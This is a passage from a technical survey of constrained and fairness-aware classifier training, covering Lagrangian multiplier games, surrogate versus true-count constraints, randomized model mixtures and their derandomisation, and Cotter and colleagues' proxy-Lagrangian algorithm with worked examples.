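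$$\ell_+'<\ell_-',\qquad \ell_+'-\ell_-'=m_A'-m_B',\qquad \tfrac12(\ell_+'+\ell_-')=\lambda\,\big[q\,m_A'+(1-q)\,m_B'\big].$$

A strictly convex function has its minimum at a positive score exactly when its slope at zero is negative, so only the slopes at zero matter. Under the second and third conditions, the slope of the expected loss at zero is $(\ell_+'-\ell_-')$ times the left-hand side of the rule for the best classifier. The first condition makes that factor negative, so the best score is positive exactly when the best classifier predicts positive. Song and colleagues derive similar conditions for equal opportunity.

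Logistic regression with the covariance term of Zafar and colleagues meets the conditions. The logistic loss has slopes of −½ and ½, and the covariance term has slopes of $q-1$ and $q$, so the first slope minus the second is −1 in both cases. If the fairness term were twice as steep, training would produce the best classifier for a weight of $2\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$. This matters to someone who chose $\lambda$ to set a specific trade-off, but much less to someone who adjusts it until the true gap is small enough.

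The result is consistent with the finding that a covariance limit can leave a large true gap. For a suitable weight, the covariance term pushes the decisions in the right direction, but its value doesn't measure the true gap. This supports Lohaus and colleagues' approach of choosing the weight by measuring that gap directly.

There is also an upper limit on the weight. For logistic regression with the covariance term, the best score at $x$ is the one whose sigmoid equals

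$$S(x)=\eta(x)-\lambda\,\big(g(x)-q\big),$$

and no such score exists if $S(x)$ is outside the range from 0 to 1. Take a case with a 20% chance of being positive and a 90% chance of belonging to $A$, where $A$ is half of the population. Once $\lambda$ is above 0.5, $S(x)$ is negative, and the objective keeps falling as the score goes to minus infinity.

This limit helps to explain why covariance constraints have little effect on the decisions of flexible models. A model that can memorise its training data can fit each training case as if its label were certain, with $\eta$ equal to 0 or 1. For a member of $A$ with a negative label, $S(x)$ is then below zero for any positive weight. Training can lower the covariance by pushing that person's score further down, limited only by regularisation. This changes no decision, because the prediction was already negative.

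Song and colleagues also bound the effect of imperfect training when the conditions hold. For logistic regression with the covariance term, if the surrogate objective is within $e$ of its minimum, the count-based objective is within $\sqrt{e/2}$ of its own. For example, an excess of 0.02 in the surrogate objective means an excess of at most 0.1 in the count-based one. In simulations with 20,000 cases, the excess was lowest when the weight and the cost settings matched the theory. It rose steeply once $\lambda$ passed the upper limit of about 1.18 for that data.

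They also tested the approach on 150,000 consumer credit records, of which 6.7% showed a serious delinquency within two years. They aimed to detect delinquent borrowers under 25 at the same rate as older ones. Their SVM weighted a missed delinquency four times as heavily as a false alarm. With no fairness term, the gap in detection rates was 12.7 percentage points. At $\lambda=0.9$ the gap was 0.15 points, with practically no change in the weighted error, but at $\lambda=2$ it was 48.9 points. Song and colleagues attribute the increase to the linear fairness term, whose effect grows with $\lambda$ while the hinge loss can offset only a limited amount of it. A logistic model had its smallest gap, about half a point, near $\lambda=0.4$.

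The large reduction from 12.7 points is convincing, but the gap for new borrowers could easily be a few points rather than 0.15. Only about 217 of the borrowers were both under 25 and delinquent, so detecting one more of them changes the group's rate by nearly half a point. Song and colleagues also chose the best weight using the same predictions they used to report the gap.

The best weight differed by more than a factor of two between the two models, so an engineer can't reuse one model's weight for another. A search like that of Lohaus and colleagues can find a single weight. With several limits, each has its own weight, and changing one weight affects the others, so most methods adjust the weights (the multipliers) during training, in a game between the model and the multipliers.

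## The zero-sum game with relaxed constraints

Let $g_0(\theta)$ be the loss, and write each of the $m$ limits as $g_i(\theta)\le 0$, so that $g_i$ is the constraint violation. With a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge 0$ for each limit, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda)=g_0(\theta)+\lambda_1\,g_1(\theta)+\dots+\lambda_m\,g_m(\theta).$$

The constrained problem is equivalent to finding $\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge0}\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda)$. If a model breaks a limit, a large enough multiplier makes the Lagrangian arbitrarily large, so that model cannot be the minimum. If a model meets every limit, the Lagrangian is largest when all multipliers are zero, where it equals the loss. Researchers describe this as a two-player game in which one player chooses the model to lower the Lagrangian and the other chooses the multipliers to raise it. The game is zero-sum because every gain for one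 player is an equal loss for the other.

### One round of training

The simplest algorithm alternates small steps for the two players. Ramirez and colleagues update the multipliers first and then the model:

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_i+\eta_\lambda\,g_i(\theta)\big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda).$$

The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $\lambda_i$ is $g_i(\theta)$, so a multiplier rises in proportion to the violation and falls when the model satisfies the constraint with slack. The step sizes $\eta_\lambda$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the multipliers and the model parameters change.

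In this example, the five cases again have scores of 2.1, 0.9, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.6, and the required positive rate is 80%. The only parameter is an amount added to every score, the surrogate is the sigmoid, both step sizes are 1 and the loss is ignored. The sigmoids average 55.9%, so the relaxed violation is 0.241 and the multiplier rises from zero to 0.241. The average rises at a rate of 0.185 per unit added to the scores, so the model's step adds $0.241\times0.185$, or about 0.045, to every score. In the next round the violation is 0.233, the multiplier reaches 0.474 and the step is 0.088. The constraint's effect on the scores keeps growing until it outweighs any opposing effect from the loss. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no model can meet the limit.

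### Constraints against fixed penalties

Setting $\eta_\lambda=0$ turns this algorithm into training with a fixed penalty, because the multiplier stays at its initial value. Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on the task described earlier, where the average predicted probability of one class must be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spanning six orders of magnitude, first as the penalty weight and then as the multiplier's step size. No penalty weight came close to 70%. A weight of 1 gave an average of 54%, and the next value, 2.15, gave at least 75%. With an adjustable multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes hit the target, and the other five were too small for the multiplier to grow in time. Accuracy with the adjustable multiplier was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty weight closest to the target.

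This comparison makes penalties look worse than they are. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable weight may well exist between 1 and 2.15, and a few more runs might be enough to find it. Each run took about five seconds, but the search takes more computation for large models. In another of their examples, where a neural network must work with half of its parameters removed, finding a good penalty weight took seven full training runs, while a constrained method needs one. Updating the multipliers added 5% to the running time in the first task and under 2% in the second.

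Cotter and colleagues prefer constraints to penalties partly because the weights on several penalties interact, whereas a constraint such as 80% recall in India means the same thing however many other constraints the classifier has.

Penalties suit goals that have no clear threshold, such as a general preference for simpler models. They fit into existing training software, and moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and the remedies add their own settings. Ramirez and colleagues accept these points, but object that lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement in a way that can pass for routine tuning, while changing a stated limit from 80% to 75% is easy to see.

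### Why both players use the surrogate

Many methods use the surrogate to update both the model and the multiplier. Only the model's update needs it, because that update requires a gradient. The multiplier's update requires just the size of the constraint violation, which an engineer could find by counting.

The main advantage of relaxed constraints is that both players act on one function, which has a gradient everywhere it is needed. If the loss and the surrogate constraints are convex in the parameters, and both players choose from bounded convex sets, the minimax theorem guarantees a saddle point, which is a model and a set of multipliers that neither player can improve on alone. The model at this point solves the relaxed problem. Training also takes little computation, because the Lagrangian is a weighted sum of averages and a small random batch of cases gives an unbiased estimate of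 both players' gradients. A penalty of the form $\max(0,g_i)$ does not allow this, because checking whether $g_i$ is positive takes a pass over all the data. However, counting decisions in a batch would take just as little computation, so saving computation is no reason to use a surrogate to update the multipliers.

Several of these methods come from Neyman-Pearson classification. Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2010), in *Tuning Support Vector Machines for Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Classification*, use an SVM with a separate cost for each kind of error, so the ratio of costs acts as a multiplier. They warn that ordinary cross-validation can estimate the errors too poorly to choose this ratio well. Gasso, Pappaioannou and colleagues (2010), in *Batch and online learning algorithms for nonconvex Neyman-Pearson classification*, limit the false negative rate and offer a stochastic gradient method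 for large data sets. They replace the error counts with the ramp loss in both the objective and the constraint. Eban and colleagues (2017) use the hinge loss in both the objective and the constraint for AUC and related targets, train the model and the multiplier together by stochastic gradients, and keep the last model.

The drawback is that the saddle point satisfies the relaxed constraint, not the original one. With the five scores above, the positive rate reaches 80% when every score rises by 0.3. The sigmoid average reaches 80% only after a rise of 1.5, and the multiplier keeps growing until then. With the hinge, the required rise is 1.6, which makes all five cases positive.

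The same thing happens on real data. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, trained linear models on the Adult census data and required recall among women, men, Black people and white people to be at least 95% of overall recall. Without constraints, recall among Black people was 82% of overall recall on test data, and the error rate was 14.2%. With the hinge in both updates, that ratio rose to 126%, far above the required 95%, and the error rate rose to 16.3%. Cotter and colleagues argue that many limits, including legal thresholds, refer to the number of positive predictions, so training should aim at that number.

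### A small case that never settles

Without convexity, the game may have no saddle point at all, even if every function is smooth. Consider a model with one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1, a loss of $-\theta^2$ and the limit $\theta\le0.5$. The best feasible choice is $\theta=0.5$, with a loss of −0.25. The Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda)=-\theta^2+\lambda(\theta-0.5).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$ this curve is concave, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. Its value is $-1+0.5\lambda$ at $\theta=1$ and $-0.5\lambda$ at $\theta=0$, so the minimum is at $\theta=1$ when $\lambda<1$ and at $\theta=0$ when $\lambda>1$. The table shows the rounds when $\lambda$ starts at zero with a step size of 0.6 and each round fully minimises the Lagrangian over $\theta$.

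| Round | Multiplier | Model's choice of $\theta$ | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.5 |

From round 4 on, the last two states alternate forever. A smaller step for the multiplier keeps it closer to 1, but $\theta$ still jumps between the ends of its range. Updating $\theta$ by small gradient steps doesn't help either, because they push it away from the middle. For the same reason, no fixed penalty weight leads to $\theta = 0.5$.

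The game has an equilibrium if the model may be random. At $\lambda=1$, $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$ both give the minimum Lagrangian, −0.5, so a model that picks either with equal probability cannot do better. Its average $\theta$ is 0.5, which equals the limit, so changing $\lambda$ does not change the expected Lagrangian. This mixture has an expected loss of −0.5, lower than that of any single feasible model. It meets the limit only on average, because the model with $\theta=1$ exceeds it by 0.5.

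The augmented Lagrangian method is another remedy, and it makes a single model stable by also penalising the square of the violation. Near the limit in this example, the penalty adds $\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\theta-0.5)^2$. For $\rho>2$ the sum curves upwards, and with $\lambda=1$ its lowest point is at $\theta=0.5$. Ramirez and colleagues tested an equivalent way of damping the multiplier on a similar problem, minimising $\cos x$ with a cap on $\sin x$, and found the right solution at all eight levels of the cap. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* notes that $\rho$ needs tuning and can make the problem numerically unstable.

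### What a mixture guarantees

Cotter and colleagues prove that an approximate equilibrium is enough. Suppose training produces models $\theta^{(1)},\dots,\theta^{(T)}$ and multipliers $\lambda^{(1)},\dots,\lambda^{(T)}$, where the multipliers in each round add up to at most $R$. Suppose also that

$$\max_{\lambda}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathcal L(\theta^{(t)},\lambda)\;-\;\min_\theta\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda^{(t)})\ \le\ \varepsilon,$$

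which means that the two players together could gain at most $\varepsilon$ by switching to their best fixed choices. Now draw one of the $T$ models at random for each decision. The expected loss of this mixture is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the best single feasible model, and its expected violation of any limit is at most $\varepsilon/(R-\Lambda)$, where $\Lambda<R$ is the sum of the average multipliers.

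For the first part, setting $\lambda=0$ in the first term leaves the mixture's expected loss. The second term is at most the loss of the best feasible model, because that model's violations are zero or negative. For the second part, let $v>0$ be the largest expected violation. Putting the whole weight $R$ on the corresponding limit makes the first term equal to the expected loss plus $Rv$. The second term is at most the expected loss plus $\Lambda v$, since the minimum cannot exceed the mixture's own value. Subtracting gives $(R-\Lambda)v\le\varepsilon$.

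The bound is useful only if $R$ is well above $\Lambda$. If some model meets every limit by a margin $\gamma$, and the loss varies by at most $B$, then $\Lambda\le(\varepsilon+B)/\gamma$. With $B=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.1$ (ten percentage points), $\Lambda$ is at most 10.1, and setting $R=20.1$ keeps the expected violation to at most 0.1 percentage points.

Such a guarantee can require very many rounds. For one rate constraint, and a model that minimises the Lagrangian exactly in each round, Cotter and colleagues' convergence result gives $\varepsilon=R\sqrt{2/T}$. Reaching $\varepsilon=0.01$ in the example would take about eight million rounds. They instead trained with ordinary stochastic gradients, which have no such guarantee on non-convex problems, and saved 100 models during training.

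### Shrinking the mixture

A mixture of 100 neural networks is awkward to store and check. Cotter and colleagues show how to cut it down to at most $m+1$ models for $m$ limits. They measure the loss and the violations of every saved model once and then choose probabilities $p_t$ by solving a linear program:

$$\min_{p}\ \sum_t p_t\,g_0(\theta^{(t)})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t p_t\,g_i(\theta^{(t)})\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for each } i,\qquad \sum_t p_t=1,\quad p_t\ge0 .$$

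Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the feasible region, where $T$ of the conditions hold with equality. One of these is that the probabilities add up to 1, and at most $m$ are limits, so the remaining conditions, at least $T-m-1$ of them, each set a probability to zero.

Suppose, for instance, that positive predictions are capped at 50%, $\varepsilon=0$, and four saved models have these rates:

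| Model | Error rate | Positive rate | Probability in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 1/3 |
| 2 | 12% | 55% | 0 |
| 3 | 14% | 45% | 2/3 |
| 4 | 20% | 30% | 0 |

The best mixture has an error rate of 12.7% and a positive rate of exactly 50%. Drawing all four models equally often would give an error rate of 14%. If the original mixture satisfies the program's limits, the smaller one can't be worse, because equal probabilities were also an option.

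In the census experiment, shrinking reduced the hinge-trained mixture from 100 models to three and the test error from 16.3% to 15.5%. Recall among Black people fell from 126% to 111% of overall recall. In a second experiment, on recognising handwritten digits distorted in four ways, the program kept a single model.

### Keeping the true counts with a cost-sensitive solver

The game can also stay zero-sum without any surrogate if something else can minimise the Lagrangian. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, assume a solver for cost-sensitive classification, where each example has its own cost for a positive and a negative prediction. For fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian of a count-based problem has exactly this form. Under demographic parity, a negative prediction for example $i$ costs 1 if its label is positive and 0 otherwise.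 A positive prediction costs

$$I[y_i=0]+\frac{\lambda_{a_i}}{q_{a_i}}-\sum_a\lambda_a,$$

where $a_i$ is the example's group, $q_a$ is the share of group $a$, and $\lambda_a$ may be negative because it combines the multipliers for the two directions of the equality.

If groups $A$ and $B$ are the same size, $\lambda_A=0.1$ and $\lambda_B=0$, a positive prediction adds 0.1 to the loss in $A$ and subtracts 0.1 in $B$. The solver can treat this as weighted classification, where positive examples in $A$ and negative examples in $B$ have weight 0.9 and the rest have weight 1.1. If the penalty in $A$ rises to 1.2, a positive prediction has a higher loss than a negative one even on $A$'s positive examples, so the solver treats those examples as negative, with weight 0.2.

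The algorithm starts with equal multipliers and calls the solver once per round. It counts the resulting violations and adds them to a running total for each limit. The multipliers are proportional to the exponentials of these totals, scaled so that their sum stays below a bound $B$. Training stops when neither player can gain more than a chosen amount $\nu$, and the output is an equally weighted mixture of all the classifiers found so far. Apart from sampling error, the true violation is at most $(1+2\nu)/B$. With $B=10$, the violation can therefore still be about ten percentage points. A larger $B$ lowers this maximum, but the number of rounds the theory requires grows with $B^2$.

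*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends this reduction to more than two classes.

The assumption about the solver is strong, because minimising a weighted count of errors has the same zero gradient as the original problem. Cotter and colleagues say that the assumption sidesteps non-differentiable constraints. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which minimise smooth losses. The solver therefore still uses a surrogate, though the multipliers depend on true counts.

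Agarwal and colleagues also propose a way to get a single classifier, which is to train one for each point in a grid of multipliers and pick the one with the best trade-off. With two groups, the grid has one dimension for demographic parity and two for equalised odds. With four groups it has three and six, which they consider too many to search. On test data the grid search closely matched the mixture, though it sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps on the training data. In the example with $-\theta^2$, even a very fine grid would offer only the two extreme models.

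### Removing the randomness

Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, note that randomness can make a classifier problematic in practice. Two loan applicants with identical records may get different decisions, and a rejected applicant may succeed by applying again. How often the classifier draws a model also matters. Suppose it is equally likely to draw a model that approves everyone or one that approves nobody. If it draws anew for each of 1,000 applicants, it approves about 50% of them, usually to within three percentage points. If it draws once a day, it approves everyone on some days and nobody on others.

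The mixture of Agarwal and colleagues also requires storing every intermediate model, so *FIFA* (2022) recommends the grid search for large models.

*Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) shows that a random classifier can outperform every deterministic one on some performance measures when many cases share the same probability of being positive, like the tied loan applicants in the section on thresholds. An optimal classifier can choose randomly between fixed thresholds, for example using 0.2 as the threshold with probability 0.3 and 0.4 with probability 0.7. Using a single threshold and choosing randomly only among the cases tied at it is simpler and also optimal.

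The most obvious way to remove the randomness, approving everyone whom the mixture approves with probability at least one half, can greatly change the approval rate. If each of 1,000 people has a 60% chance of approval, this rule approves all of them, raising the expected rate from 60% to 100%. Another option is to average the few models left after shrinking, or have them vote, but Cotter and colleagues offer this only as a heuristic.

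Hashing keeps the rates much closer to the random classifier's than rounding does. A hash function turns each person's record into a fixed but random-looking number between 0 and 1, and the classifier approves the person if that number is below their approval probability. About 600 of the 1,000 people are then approved, and the same record always gets the same decision. A review published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference where the method appeared, summarises the results as close to the random classifier's and better than rounding.

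However, two nearly identical records can have very different hash values, so similar people often get opposite decisions. A rejected applicant could also change an irrelevant detail to get a new hash value. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) therefore looks for deterministic classifiers that preserve the overall rates and treat similar people alike, which gives more protection against such manipulation.

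### When one model is enough

A single deterministic model from a rich class can sometimes replace a randomized mixture. If one function approves everyone and another approves nobody, a flexible class may also contain a function that splices them, following the first in one region of the feature space and the second elsewhere. With suitable regions, the spliced function approves exactly half of the population. Hashing is an extreme version of splicing. Recent theory uses splicing to show when the duality gap closes, meaning that the best value of the constrained problem equals the highest value attainable in the dual problem over the multipliers.

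*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) applies this idea to goals that demand exact equality, such as demographic parity. The guarantee for mixtures above needs a model that satisfies the constraints with a margin, which is impossible for an equality. Requiring the squared gap to be at most zero leaves no margin either. Splitting the equality into two inequalities with slack $s$ allows a margin of at most $s$. With a loss range of 1 and a small $\varepsilon$, the bound on the multipliers is then about 20 for a slack of five percentage points and about 1,000 for a slack of 0.1 points.

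Barthakur and Chamon keep the equality constraint and let its multiplier take either sign. They replace the margin requirement with a condition that models can miss the target slightly in every direction. For demographic parity between two groups, this means one model must slightly favour $A$ and another must slightly favour $B$. They also assume that no single case has positive probability and that the model class is close to one that allows splicing. They then bound the difference between the best value of the true problem and the value that training on a sample aims for. The bound requires losses that change at a limited rate, which excludes counts, so it covers a smoothed version of demographic parity but not the decision rates themselves.

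A small duality gap means that the dual problem's optimal value is close to the best value achievable under the constraints, but a user also needs a model that meets the limits. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* studies this problem through the dual function $d(\lambda)=\min_\theta\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda)$, the lowest value of the Lagrangian for each set of multipliers. Where $d$ is differentiable, its slope with respect to each multiplier is the amount by which the model that minimises the Lagrangian violates the corresponding limit. If $d$ is differentiable at its maximum, the slope is zero for any positive multiplier, so the model meets that limit exactly.

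In the example with $-\theta^2$, the dual function rises with slope 0.5 until $\lambda=1$ and then falls with slope −0.5. These slopes are the violations of the two extreme models, and at $\lambda=1$ we can infer from the multiplier only that some average of them is zero. The paper calls its measure of the resulting uncertainty the closure-realization gap. If this gap is zero and the trained models satisfy a further condition on their behavior as the sample grows, one deterministic model can come as close as desired to meeting the limits and achieving the best loss. Otherwise, the returned model may break the limits by as much as the gap, however much data is available.

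## Relaxing the constraint for only one player

Only the model needs a surrogate, because the multipliers' updates use only the size of each violation. In their 2018 paper on two-player games, Cotter and colleagues use this fact to train the model on a surrogate $\tilde g_i$ while updating the multipliers with the true violation $g_i$. Their term for a surrogate that only one player uses is "proxy constraint."

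The five-score example from the previous section shows the difference. The set-up is the same, with a required positive rate of 80%, but now has a loss of $s^2/2$, where $s$ is the amount added to every score. This loss pulls $s$ towards zero.

| The multiplier responds to | Final multiplier | Added to every score | Positive rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sigmoid average | 11.6 | 1.49 | 80% | 1.12 |
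| The true count | 1.8 | 0.32 | 80% | 0.05 |

With the true count, the multiplier rises by 0.2 each round and stops after the ninth, when the fourth case crosses the threshold. With the sigmoid average, it keeps rising long after that. Both models end up with the same positive rate, but the second has a far lower loss.

### The two proxy-Lagrangians

For problems with $m$ limits, Cotter and colleagues use $m+1$ non-negative weights that add up to 1. The first weight applies to the loss and the others to the limits. The two players have different objectives:

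$$\mathcal L_\theta=\lambda_1\,g_0(\theta)+\big[\lambda_2\,\tilde g_1(\theta)+\dots+\lambda_{m+1}\,\tilde g_m(\theta)\big],\qquad \mathcal L_\lambda=\lambda_2\,g_1(\theta)+\dots+\lambda_{m+1}\,g_m(\theta).$$

The model player minimises $\mathcal L_\theta$, which contains the loss and the proxies, while the multiplier player maximises $\mathcal L_\lambda$, which contains only the true violations.

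Dividing $\mathcal L_\theta$ by $\lambda_1$ gives an ordinary Lagrangian with multipliers $\lambda_{i+1}/\lambda_1$. For example, weights of 0.25 on the loss and 0.75 on a single limit give that limit a multiplier of 3. These multipliers can be arbitrarily large, so the method needs no separate bound $R$ on them. The multiplier player does best with $\lambda_1=0$ if the model breaks a limit, and with $\lambda_1=1$ if the model meets every limit with room to spare. $\lambda_1$ therefore indicates how close the recent models have been to feasible.

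### External regret, swap regret and the weaker equilibrium

The game is no longer zero-sum, because a gain for one player need not be a loss for the other. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices, possibly random, where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Linear programming can find one efficiently in a finite zero-sum game. In general two-player games, finding one is PPAD-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would solve every problem in a large class for which nobody knows a fast method.

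Cotter and colleagues therefore look for a weaker equilibrium, which they define through regret. A player's external regret is the amount it could have gained by sticking to the single best choice in every round. Its swap regret is the amount it could have gained by following the best rule of the form "whenever you put weight on this choice, put it on that one instead". Swap regret is the stricter test because the rule can pick a separate replacement for each choice.

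The model player needs only low external regret, but the multiplier player needs low swap regret. In this invented example with two limits, the odd and even rounds alternate:

| Rounds | Violation of limit 1 | Violation of limit 2 | Weights on loss, limit 1, limit 2 | Value of $\mathcal L_\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Even | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.1 |

The multiplier player averages 0.05, while any fixed weights would average zero, so it has no external regret. But the final classifier draws each saved model with a probability proportional to its $\lambda_1$, so it uses only the model from the odd rounds, which breaks limit 1 by ten percentage points. Swap regret detects this violation because moving the loss's weight to limit 1 would have raised the player's average to 0.1.

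With a single constraint, low external regret would be enough. The player who sets the weights could then move weight from the loss only to that constraint, and always choosing the constraint would gain exactly as much as this swap.

The 2018 draft on rate constraints calls the result a semi-coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint distribution over models and weights in which the model player can gain almost nothing by switching to any fixed model, and the multiplier player can gain almost nothing by using a rule that replaces each choice of weights with another.

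### The algorithm

To keep swap regret low, the algorithm maintains a square matrix $M$ with $m+1$ rows and columns. Every entry starts at $1/(m+1)$, and each column always adds up to 1. Column $i$ is a rule for redistributing the weight on item $i$. Each round has six steps:

1. Find weights $\lambda$ that the matrix leaves unchanged, so that $M\lambda=\lambda$. These weights are called a stationary distribution of $M$.
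2. Use a random batch of cases to estimate the gradient of $\mathcal L_\theta$ with respect to the model's parameters.
3. Count the true violations on a batch and write them as $\Delta=(0,g_1,\dots,g_m)$. The zero belongs to the loss.
4. Take a gradient step, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_\theta$, and move $\theta$ back into its permitted range if necessary.
5. Multiply every entry of the matrix by an exponential factor, $M_{ji}\leftarrow M_{ji}\,e^{\eta_\lambda\lambda_i\Delta_j}$.
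6. Divide each column by its sum.

Steps 5 and 6 move each column towards the violated limits, and move it faster if its item currently has more weight. Because $M\lambda=\lambda$, applying the learned swapping rule would not change the weights. The player's regret against the best swapping rule therefore equals the regret of the learned matrix against the best fixed matrix, which multiplicative updates are known to keep low.

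With one limit, a violation of 0.2 and $\eta_\lambda=1$, the weights start at 0.5 and 0.5. Step 5 multiplies the lower entry of each column by $e^{0.1}$, and after step 6 both columns are (0.475, 0.525), so these are the new weights. If the violation is still 0.2 in the next round, the weights become 0.45 and 0.55. Over the two rounds, the equivalent ordinary multiplier rises from 1 to 1.11 and then to 1.22. The matrix takes little memory, with only 10,201 entries for 100 limits.

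### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that every proxy is an upper bound, $\tilde g_i(\theta)\ge g_i(\theta)$ for all $\theta$. It also assumes that the models and weights from $T$ rounds satisfy

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathcal L_\theta(\theta^{(t)},\lambda^{(t)})-\inf_{\theta^*}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathcal L_\theta(\theta^*,\lambda^{(t)})\le\varepsilon_\theta,$$

$$\max_{M^*}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathcal L_\lambda(\theta^{(t)},M^*\lambda^{(t)})-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathcal L_\lambda(\theta^{(t)},\lambda^{(t)})\le\varepsilon_\lambda .$$

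Here $M^*$ ranges over all matrices with non-negative entries whose columns add up to 1. Let $\bar\theta$ be the random model that equals $\theta^{(t)}$ with probability $\lambda_1^{(t)}/\sum_s\lambda_1^{(s)}$, and let $\bar\lambda_1$ be the average of $\lambda_1^{(t)}$. Then

$$\mathbb E[g_0(\bar\theta)]\le\inf_{\theta^*:\ \tilde g_i(\theta^*)\le0\text{ for all }i}g_0(\theta^*)+\frac{\varepsilon_\theta+\varepsilon_\lambda}{\bar\lambda_1},\qquad \max_i\mathbb E[g_i(\bar\theta)]\le\frac{\varepsilon_\lambda}{\bar\lambda_1}.$$

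If some model $\theta'$ also satisfies every proxy with a margin, $\tilde g_i(\theta')\le-\gamma$, and the loss varies by at most $B$, then

$$\bar\lambda_1\ge\frac{\gamma-\varepsilon_\theta-\varepsilon_\lambda}{\gamma+B}.$$

Moving the loss's weight to limit $i$ would raise the multiplier player's average payoff by the average of $\lambda_1^{(t)}g_i(\theta^{(t)})$. The gain from this swap is at most $\varepsilon_\lambda$, and dividing by $\bar\lambda_1$ gives the bound on the violations.

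The multiplier player would get zero by moving all the weight to the loss, so its actual average is at least $-\varepsilon_\lambda$. The proxies are upper bounds, so their weighted average is also at least $-\varepsilon_\lambda$. Comparing the model player's average with that of the best model that satisfies the proxies then gives the bound on the loss.

For example, take $B=1$, $\gamma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon_\theta=\varepsilon_\lambda=0.001$. Then $\bar\lambda_1$ is at least 0.089, the expected violation is at most 1.1 percentage points, and the expected loss is at most 0.022 above the comparison value.

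One bound covers violations of the true limits, while the other compares the loss only with that of models that satisfy the proxies. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that this bound on the loss is no better than the one they get when both players use the proxies, but they expect better results in practice because the true limits usually allow many more models.

### When no model satisfies the proxies

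If no model satisfies all the proxy constraints, the bound on the loss has no model to compare against. The theorem then doesn't rule out a $\bar\lambda_1$ near zero, so the bound on the violations may also be useless. As the section on smooth losses showed, no model satisfies the proxies built from any convex upper bound when two groups' rates must be close in both directions. The theorem therefore gives no advance guarantee for demographic parity with hinge proxies.

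Some limits that look one-sided have the same problem. In the census experiment, recall among women and among men had to be at least 95% of overall recall. With a convex upper bound $\varphi$, the condition for women becomes

$$0.95\operatorname*{avg}_{\text{all}}\varphi(z)+\operatorname*{avg}_{\text{women}}\varphi(-z)\ \le\ 1,$$

where the averages cover only people with a positive label. The condition for men has the same form. Averaging the two in proportion to group size gives

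$$\operatorname*{avg}_{\text{all}}\big[0.95\,\varphi(z)+\varphi(-z)\big]\ \le\ 1 .$$

But the expression in brackets is at least 1.9 for every score, because $\varphi(z)+\varphi(-z)$ is at least 2. No model could satisfy these proxies, so the theorem's guarantee on the loss did not cover this experiment. Training can still work in such cases, because the multipliers stop rising once the true counts meet the limits.

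A non-convex upper bound, such as the shifted ramp $\max(0,\min(1,1+wz))$, can avoid the contradiction. The ramp's values at $z$ and $-z$ add up to 1 for every score at least $1/w$ from the threshold, so a model with few scores closer than that can satisfy both directions of a parity limit with a margin. But because the bound is not convex, only the version of the theory that assumes an ideal optimiser applies.

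### Ideal optimisers and stochastic gradients

The theorem says what follows if both regrets are low, but training still has to make them low. For non-convex models, Cotter and colleagues assume an optimiser that always comes within $\rho$ of the minimum of $\mathcal L_\theta$. If no violation exceeds 1 in size, the two errors are then

$$\varepsilon_\theta=\rho,\qquad \varepsilon_\lambda=2\sqrt{\frac{(m+1)\ln(m+1)}{T}} .$$

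With four limits, lowering $\varepsilon_\lambda$ to 0.001 takes about 32 million rounds. No ideal optimiser exists for neural networks in general. Cotter and colleagues also note that anyone who had one would not need proxies, which replace constraints that are hard to optimise.

For stochastic gradients, they prove a similar result if the loss and the proxies are convex in the parameters, as with a linear model and the hinge loss. The true limits can still be non-convex and discontinuous. Both errors again shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, but with larger constants. Guaranteeing the same $\varepsilon_\lambda$ of 0.001 with 95% probability takes about 3.9 billion rounds, while their census experiment ran for 5,000. This is a worst-case figure, so real training may need far fewer rounds, but the theory gives no useful bound for a run as short as the experiment's.

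Cotter and colleagues again train neural networks using stochastic gradients, without a guarantee, and then shrink the mixture, this time using the true violations. They search for the smallest tolerance $\varepsilon$ in the linear program that some mixture of the saved models can meet.

### Ordinary multipliers with true counts

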